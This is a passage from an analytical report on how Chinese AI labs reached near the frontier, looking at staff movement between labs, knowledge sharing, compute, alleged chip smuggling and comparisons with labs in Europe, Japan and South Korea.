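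The Hoover Institution also reports that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treats this as a sign that America fails to keep the researchers it trains. The sample can't show that, because it includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers and so leaves out nearly everyone who went to the United States and stayed. Epoch AI believes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions remain there, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. More may be returning to China than before, as *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports, but a study of DeepSeek alone can't measure how many.

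It also cannot show how much the five labs' staff have in common, because that would require the same data for Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Qwen.

### Who has moved

Chinese AI companies have been hiring from one another since the first rush to build language models. In *AI人才3次大迁徙* (徐, 2026), the recruiter Zhao Jie describes three waves of hiring. Companies first competed for the team behind Baidu's Ernie models, then for staff at the six best-known start-ups, which include Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and then for people at Alibaba and DeepSeek. Many who left Baidu in the first wave went to the start-ups, according to *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (Tech星球, 2026). Baidu may have trained some of the people who built near-frontier models elsewhere, though it has not had such a model of its own.

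Tech星球 counted more than 100 moves by senior AI staff in the year to November 2026, though its count is incomplete. Nearly 70 people left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models. About 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Tech星球 says a few went to Alibaba to work on RL and training infrastructure. ByteDance employs so many AI staff that 70 departures don't necessarily mean it is in trouble.

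Direct moves between the five labs are harder to find. The clearest case comes from *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article in 智能涌现, a Chinese outlet that covers AI. An industry source told the outlet that Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, had moved to Moonshot and worked on Kimi K3. Cheng's main task there was post-training for programming agents, a field in which Zhipu was already strong. K3 turned out to be good at agentic programming, but hundreds of other decisions also affected that result.

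DeepSeek's author lists give a better measure of departures for one lab. *DeepSeek-V4* marks ten of about 270 research and engineering authors as having left, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* marks nine more. The first ten include Daya Guo, one of R1's 18 core contributors, who left after the V3.2 report of December 2025.

Most of DeepSeek's core researchers have stayed. Zegart and Johnston identify 31 people who worked on all five of DeepSeek's early papers. In September 2026, 27 of them were still on the author list and not marked as having left. One of the four who had left, Luo Fuli, now leads Xiaomi's MiMo models. Xiaomi was among the labs that rose late and quickly, and her experience may have helped, although MiMo-V2.6 Pro uses neither of DeepSeek's main attention designs.

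So few people left this group that DeepSeek's methods probably reached Moonshot and Zhipu mostly through its papers. Hiring also seems unlikely to have played a large role in the first successes, since DeepSeek and Moonshot published their reasoning models in January 2025, before most of the moves described here.

Hiring may matter more from now on. In September 2026 DeepSeek advertised about 150 jobs for engineers with two to ten years of experience, and none for researchers (Tao, 2026, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*). The engineers it hires will have learned their trade at other companies.

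### What people take with them

Researchers use the word "recipe" for their knowledge of how to train a model, including how large to make it, how to mix the data, how to order the steps and which small tricks matter. A published report contains part of the recipe but usually leaves out most of the failed attempts. According to 智能涌现, the computing for one full experiment on a large model costs tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes more than 100 million. The highest pay packages ChinaTechNews mentions are 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year. A new employee who prevents one failed experiment may therefore save the lab more than their annual pay.

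Very few people have this experience, because few companies have enough chips to provide it. One recruiter told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training effort. A ByteDance HR employee described a similar list from 2024 with a few hundred names.

General skill is hard to separate from confidential knowledge in practice. An engineer who has seen a training run collapse still knows the cause after changing jobs, but copying the old employer's data mixture into a new project probably breaks a contract and may be trade secret theft.

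Confidential details can also spread without anyone changing jobs. 智能涌现 says technical details leak most often in job interviews, because candidates explain how their current team does things. A lab can learn what a rival is trying even if it hires none of the people it interviews. Counts of job moves therefore understate how much knowledge passes between labs.

A recipe from one lab may not work at another, though. Nathan Lambert, who toured the labs with White, tells Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that the labs test DeepSeek's new ideas and find that some don't improve their own models, because the best choice depends on a lab's chips, data and plans for the finished product. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if hiring and gossip had given them complete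 recipes.

### Conversation between rivals

Researchers at rival labs also know each other socially. White spent evenings at the same table with people from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Ant Group. Every lab on the tour cited DeepSeek's work, especially GRPO, and White found admiration rather than jealousy.

These accounts show that the labs are on friendly terms, but not what their researchers tell each other. Lambert told Shao that two to four communications staff usually sat in on the official meetings, and that some researchers had their managers in the room. Researchers are also unlikely to share secrets in front of foreign visitors. White heard that even within one company, two teams hid their intermediate results from each other.

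The researchers White met also shared American sources. They all read X every day, although China blocks it, and follow new models and data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. A discussion among American researchers can therefore reach all five labs within hours. This makes the labs' ideas more alike without any contact between them, and it is entirely lawful.

### The comparison with Silicon Valley

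American labs share people in much the same way. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers regularly move between the large companies. California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Chinese law allows such agreements for up to two years if the employer pays compensation, so on paper Chinese companies can do more to stop staff from joining rivals.

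When OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released reasoning models within about half a year, few people concluded that two of them must have stolen the method. Most knew that the companies employed similar people who read the same papers and talked to one another. The same explanation could apply to the Chinese labs, and anyone who rejects it for them needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to the labs in California.

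One such reason is that the American labs were at the frontier and the Chinese labs were behind it. Staff movement explains how a method spreads from Moonshot to Zhipu, but not where the method came from. Hiring would spread it equally well whether the first lab had invented it or learned it from an American company, lawfully or not.

Most people who change jobs take only their experience with them, but a few also steal trade secrets, including in Silicon Valley. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google to found a company that Uber soon bought, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret about self-driving cars.

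### How a common pool affects the argument

A common pool of trained people supports the conclusion that China's capacity is domestic. Several labs became capable at about the same time because each could hire people who already understood the work, and at DeepSeek most of those people seem to have learned it in China. The shared pool also weakens premise 3, because when labs depend on the same universities, their successes are not statistically independent.

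Staff movement also weakens premise 2, because a stolen method could spread from the lab that took it. How fast depends on how many people know it. Luo had already left DeepSeek when it published R1, and three of the other 30 long-standing authors left in the next 20 months, or about 6% a year. At that rate, if three people know a secret, there is a 17% chance that at least one of them leaves within a year:

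1 − 0.94³ ≈ 0.17

If 30 people know a secret, the chance that at least one of them leaves is 84%. Not everyone who leaves joins a rival or talks, and each person who does takes the secret to only one other lab. But a lab needs a team to make much use of a training method, and the method becomes harder to keep secret as the team grows. Model weights are easier to protect, because a lab can let many engineers use a model without letting any of them copy it.

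When Moonshot hires an engineer from Zhipu, Zhipu loses that engineer, whereas reading a rival's paper takes nothing from the rival. ChinaTechNews quotes a recruiter's estimate that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy spending on pre-training. If 200 people can lead that work, each company has about 17 on average. A shared pool of that size can help all the labs improve, but one lab may also gain people at another's expense. This could explain why some labs fell back as others rose, even though all of them could read the same papers.

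## Why China has many such labs while Europe, Japan and South Korea have few

Companies in Paris, Tokyo and Seoul could read the same papers and download the same open-weight models as companies in Beijing. They could also legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and they could use American models more easily, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. If these inputs were enough to bring a lab near the frontier, Europe, Japan and South Korea should each have several such labs. They don't, so the Chinese labs probably also had something the others lacked or had too little of.

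### Scores outside China and the United States

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six labs had a model scoring above 50 on the Intelligence Index in mid-July 2026. Four were American, and the other two were the Chinese labs Moonshot and Zhipu. No lab in Europe, Japan or South Korea had one, though the cut-off is strict enough that Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax also missed it.

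South Korea's government used the same index in August to judge four Korean developers. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) gives the results, which the table shows alongside the July scores.

| Model or developer | Country | Intelligence Index, July or August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 |
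| Motif 3 | South Korea | 47.4 |
| Upstage | South Korea | 37.4 |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | 35.0 |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | 31.0 |

According to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), Fable 5's own score was 62 by August, so a two- or three-point difference between a July score and an August score means little.

The leading Japanese developers mostly have other aims. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, Preferred Networks adapts its PLaMo models for finance, health care and manufacturing, and Rakuten's models are mainly for Japanese speakers. Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra can perform as well as Claude Mythos, but Fugu Ultra uses American labs' models as interchangeable parts. Coordinating other companies' models takes a different skill from training one.

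### Mistral's lost ground and recovery

Mistral, a Paris company, is Europe's leading developer. It was fairly close to the frontier in late 2024, then fell behind just as DeepSeek rose. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and training compute estimates, and shows how many months earlier an American model first scored as high.

| Release | Model | Operations in training | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
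| Nov 2024 | Mistral Large 2, updated | 21 × 10²⁴ | 128.7 | 5.0 |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 | 3.4 |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 | 1.1 |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 | 4.4 |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | No estimate | 135.3 | 7.8 |

Mistral used about six times as much computing power on Large 2 as DeepSeek used on V3, but Large 2 scored lower, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain why DeepSeek overtook Mistral. Design is part of the explanation, since Large 2 used all its parameters for every token and V3 used only a small fraction. Timing also mattered, as Mistral released its first reasoning models in June 2025, nearly five months after DeepSeek's R1.

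Still, a lag of 7.8 months is shorter than MiniMax's with M3 or Zhipu's with GLM-5. Whether Europe had a near-frontier lab in 2025 depends partly on how long a lag we allow.

The gap looked wider in early 2026. In reasoning mode, Mistral Small 4 scored 27 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while an Alibaba model of almost the same total size scored 42, according to results reposted by OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

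Mistral then caught up quickly, at least in programming. It previewed Large 4 on 6 October and released the weights later that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, Mistral reports a score of 19.7% for Large 4. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 19.3%, GLM-5.3 17.8% and Kimi K3 17.3%. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to all three, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to it 78% of the time.

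Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its comparisons leave out Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had released a few days earlier, though not yet with its weights. K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 41% for Large 4. Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026) notes that test settings can change such results considerably.

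Large 4 is weaker outside programming. Raschka (2026) gives it 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, with only 13.0 for science. These scores can't be compared with those from July and August, because Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests by the start of November. The new version may also explain much of the American labs' apparent recovery against K3.1 Pro between October and December.

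Europe has one lab whose models are competitive with the best Chinese open-weight models at some tasks. In July it arguably had none, and a comparison that changes this much in three months can't support a very strong conclusion about national ability.

### South Korea's tournament

South Korea's government tried to produce a national lab. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes a government competition that began in June 2025. The government chose five of the fifteen consortia that applied, and planned to eliminate one about every six months until two were left. In the first round, it rented computing power equivalent to about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips and spent about $45 million on data. It also offered each team $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage took the money.

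The first round ended in a dispute over Chinese components. Digital Today reported that Naver Cloud's benchmark scores were high enough to pass, but that it failed the test of independence. Naver had used Alibaba's Qwen encoders, separate networks that turn images and sound into a form the language model can process. Naver said it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. Kan and colleagues say the rules had been unclear, and the government settled them only after the teams had submitted their models. Under those rules, teams could use foreign architectures but had to train every component themselves from scratch.

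The rule allows a lab to borrow a design but not trained weights. Moonshot's K2 would have met it, because Moonshot used DeepSeek's design but did its own pre-training. Naver's case is weak evidence about Korean skill, since the encoders were a small part of the system and the team had an alternative.

The government then held an extra contest for the empty place, and Motif Technologies won it. Motif had fewer than 30 people, $17 million in funding and 768 Nvidia B200 chips. Its first model, released a year earlier, had only 2.6 billion parameters. Kan and colleagues put the total computing cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million. Motif 3 outscored every other open-weight model from outside China, including Nvidia's.

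Motif still came last in August, and the government eliminated it. Judges knew which company had made each model, so Motif may have suffered from being unknown. That can't explain its result on a government agency's separate benchmark, where it also came last, with 702.8 points against 732.4 for Upstage. The margin was small, but Motif's ten-point lead on the Intelligence Index had disappeared. Motif may have trained heavily for the kind of task in the index.

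The programme as a whole missed its target of 95% of frontier performance. Money Today reported that meeting the target would have required more than 57 points, which is what Kimi K3 had scored in July. The ministry is now considering giving its limited supply of chips to one developer instead of several.

### The same designs with different results

DeepSeek's published designs are evidently not enough on their own, since models that use them have performed very differently. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has the same number of layers, experts and shared experts as DeepSeek-V3, and the company's tournament entry, presumably that model, scored 35.0. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which also uses DeepSeek's attention designs, scored 51.

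Mistral Large 3 is a less certain case. Mistral (2025) describes it as a "granular" mixture of experts, meaning one with many small experts, the approach DeepSeekMoE made popular. Its 675 billion parameters are also close to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. These similarities suggest that Mistral followed DeepSeek, but many labs used small experts by then, and models of similar size can have different layouts.

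Mistral's Large 3 scored 23 on the Intelligence Index in early 2026. It is not a reasoning model, as Artificial Analysis notes, so much of its gap with Chinese models comes from missing post-training. A model's design determines how much compute it needs to learn, but the lab still has to do the reinforcement learning (RL) that teaches it to reason. Large 4 gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in three weeks, which Mistral attributes to more RL.

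### People, money and computing power

General measures of a country's readiness for AI don't predict where the labs are. A Federal Reserve note (2025) collects several such rankings. The International Monetary Fund's index, which covers 174 countries, ranks Japan 12th, Britain 13th and China 30th. Oxford Insights' government readiness index also ranks Japan and Britain above China. Only Stanford's index, which tracks AI activity more directly, ranks China above them, in second place with a score of 40, compared with 27 for Britain and 18 for Japan. But Stanford's index partly measures the results of a country's success in AI, so it can't fully explain that success.

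Countries differ more in how many labs they can staff than in the size of each lab. Mistral's science team has about 300 people, according to Franzen, roughly as many as DeepSeek's entire staff in spring 2026. China has an estimated 200 people who can lead a large pre-training effort, enough for about a dozen labs. A country with 20 such people might have one strong lab, or several that each lack someone essential.

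The countries differ more in their spending. Alibaba's AI segment lost about $2 billion in a single quarter of 2026, nearly six times the $350 million that South Korea budgeted for its whole programme. France and South Korea have also announced much larger sums, but mainly for data centres. France announced €109 billion of private investment in February 2025, according to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*. South Korea announced a $919 billion building plan in July 2026, but Kan and colleagues expect Anthropic or OpenAI to buy much of the capacity, and training those companies' models there would add little to South Korea's ability to build its own.

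Some of China's funding advantage came after its labs had succeeded. DeepSeek relied on money from its parent hedge fund until well after it released R1, so its rise is hard to credit to either venture capital or a state programme.

China's labs have far less computing power than the American leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined in 2025. Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts 74% of the world's computing power in the United States, which leaves 26% for China and every other country. Domestic chips do little to close the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

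Chinese labs are not short of computing power compared with labs in Europe or South Korea. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* attributes nearly all the estimated training compute behind frontier models to the United States and China. This evidence is partly circular, since a country with no frontier models has no frontier training runs to count.

Large 4 is a better comparison because it is a single model. Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. At an assumed average of 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the training run used about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has the same number of active parameters, is 9.7 × 10²⁴. So in 2026 one European lab could match a leading Chinese lab's training run, but China had several labs that could afford a run of that size.

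### Allegations about restricted chips

Chinese labs may have access to more advanced chips than American export controls were meant to allow. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. This may be legal, because American rules generally let Chinese customers use chips located in other countries, subject to sanctions lists and limits on certain uses, according to Epoch AI.

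Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of restricted chips being smuggled (moved without a licence) into China through Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). C4ADS, a group that investigates illicit trade, says Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, but that is not evidence of where the chips ended up. Some chips can also enter China legally. Nvidia was restarting production of its H200 chip for Chinese customers in spring 2026, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

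These findings are about the movement of chips and don't link any particular model from the five labs to smuggled hardware. Smuggling probably helped Chinese labs as a group, but access to Nvidia chips can't have set them apart from Mistral or SK Telecom, which could simply buy the chips. The number of chips might have, since $3 billion would buy 75,000 at an assumed $40,000 each, nearly 19 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4.

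### A market without Claude, and many attempts

American labs compete for customers in South Korea and France but largely not in China. A Korean company that wants the best programming assistant can subscribe to Claude, so a Korean developer has to match Claude or find customers with unusual needs. In China, domestic developers mostly compete with each other.

Sales in this protected market probably did not pay for much of the labs' progress. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was only $106 million. The absence of American rivals may have helped more by attracting investors, who could expect some Chinese company to eventually serve a very large market. In June 2026, the US government briefly cut foreigners off from Fable 5, which gave other countries a similar reason to invest. Mistral sells Large 4 partly on the promise that customers can run it on their own machines.

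The number of attempts could explain a great deal by itself. In the earlier example of 20 Chinese labs, each with a 0.25 chance of success, five succeed on average. Suppose another country has labs that are just as good, but only three of them. The probability that none succeeds is

0.75³ ≈ 0.42

With five labs, the chance that none gets near the frontier is still about 0.24. A country could therefore have no near-frontier lab because few companies tried, even if its labs were as capable as China's. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while South Korea's programme is down to three teams and may concentrate on one. That team would then have more chips and a better chance of succeeding, but the country would have only one attempt.

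### Why the same knowledge helps some labs more

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed the idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, in a 1990 paper of that name. They argued that a firm's research produces discoveries and also makes the firm better at using other people's. They warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later be unable to recognise what it has missed.

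A simplified version of their argument is

*K* = *R* + *aS*

where *K* is the knowledge a lab can use, *R* is its own research, *S* is the outside knowledge available to everyone, and *a* is the lab's absorptive capacity, between 0 and 1. Suppose two labs each have 20 units of their own research, and 100 units are available outside. A lab with a capacity of 0.6 ends up with 80 units, and one with a capacity of 0.2 ends up with 40. If rivals' publications double the outside knowledge to 200, the totals become 140 and 60. Both labs gain, but the gap between them doubles.

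DeepSeek's publications may have been more useful to labs that already had experience training large models. Zhipu could run the experiments that revealed why latent attention was hurting its models, and it knew its optimiser well enough to change it. A lab without that experience might have given up on the design or accepted worse results. The five Chinese labs had all trained large models before R1 appeared, so they were ready to use what DeepSeek published.

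The explanation is circular if we infer a lab's capacity from its scores, so we need separate evidence, such as how many training runs its staff have managed or whether it writes its own chip code. Years in the business are a poor measure of capacity. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared, yet Motif beat the first two on the Intelligence Index with a much newer team. Motif's experience was short but very relevant, because it had come out of a company that makes AI infrastructure software and wrote its own optimiser and low-level chip code.

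### Compliance and choice

One objection to the comparison is that companies elsewhere may obey American terms of service restricting distillation, while Chinese companies ignore them. Japanese and European firms have more to lose by breaking these terms because they have customers, offices and assets within reach of American courts. If distillation saved the Chinese labs a lot of time, the difference in the number of labs might only reflect which companies were willing to break a contract.

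This could account for some of the difference. But DeepSeek passed Mistral when large-scale distillation had barely begun, according to the dates given by Anthropic and the agencies. Foreign companies can also lawfully train on the answers of Chinese open-weight models and get some of the same benefit indirectly. Nobody outside Mistral or Motif knows exactly what data either used, so their recent gains don't prove that a lab can do without American models' answers.

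Another objection is that many capable companies never tried to reach the frontier. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent but has shown no serious interest in competing. Preferred Networks and Rakuten also chose narrower markets, so their absence from the top of the rankings is weak evidence of what they could have built. But that choice partly reflects the conditions they faced, since a company that can pay for access to Claude has less reason to spend billions on replacing it.

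This comparison covers too few countries to show which of these differences mattered most. The seven factors are people, money, chips, a protected market, rivals, state support and willingness to distil. Even if each were only high or low, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the comparison covers about four. The countries are also not independent cases, since Korean labs borrow Chinese designs.

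Comparing labs within one country avoids some of these problems. The Korean developers faced the same laws and American competition, and all could buy Nvidia chips. Yet their scores ranged from 31.0 to 47.4, a gap of 16.4 points, compared with about ten between Motif 3 and Kimi K3. Differences between companies can therefore matter as much as those between countries. The three teams that beat Motif in the tournament will share 1,000 B200 chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave South Korea to find the money and computing power for its next model.
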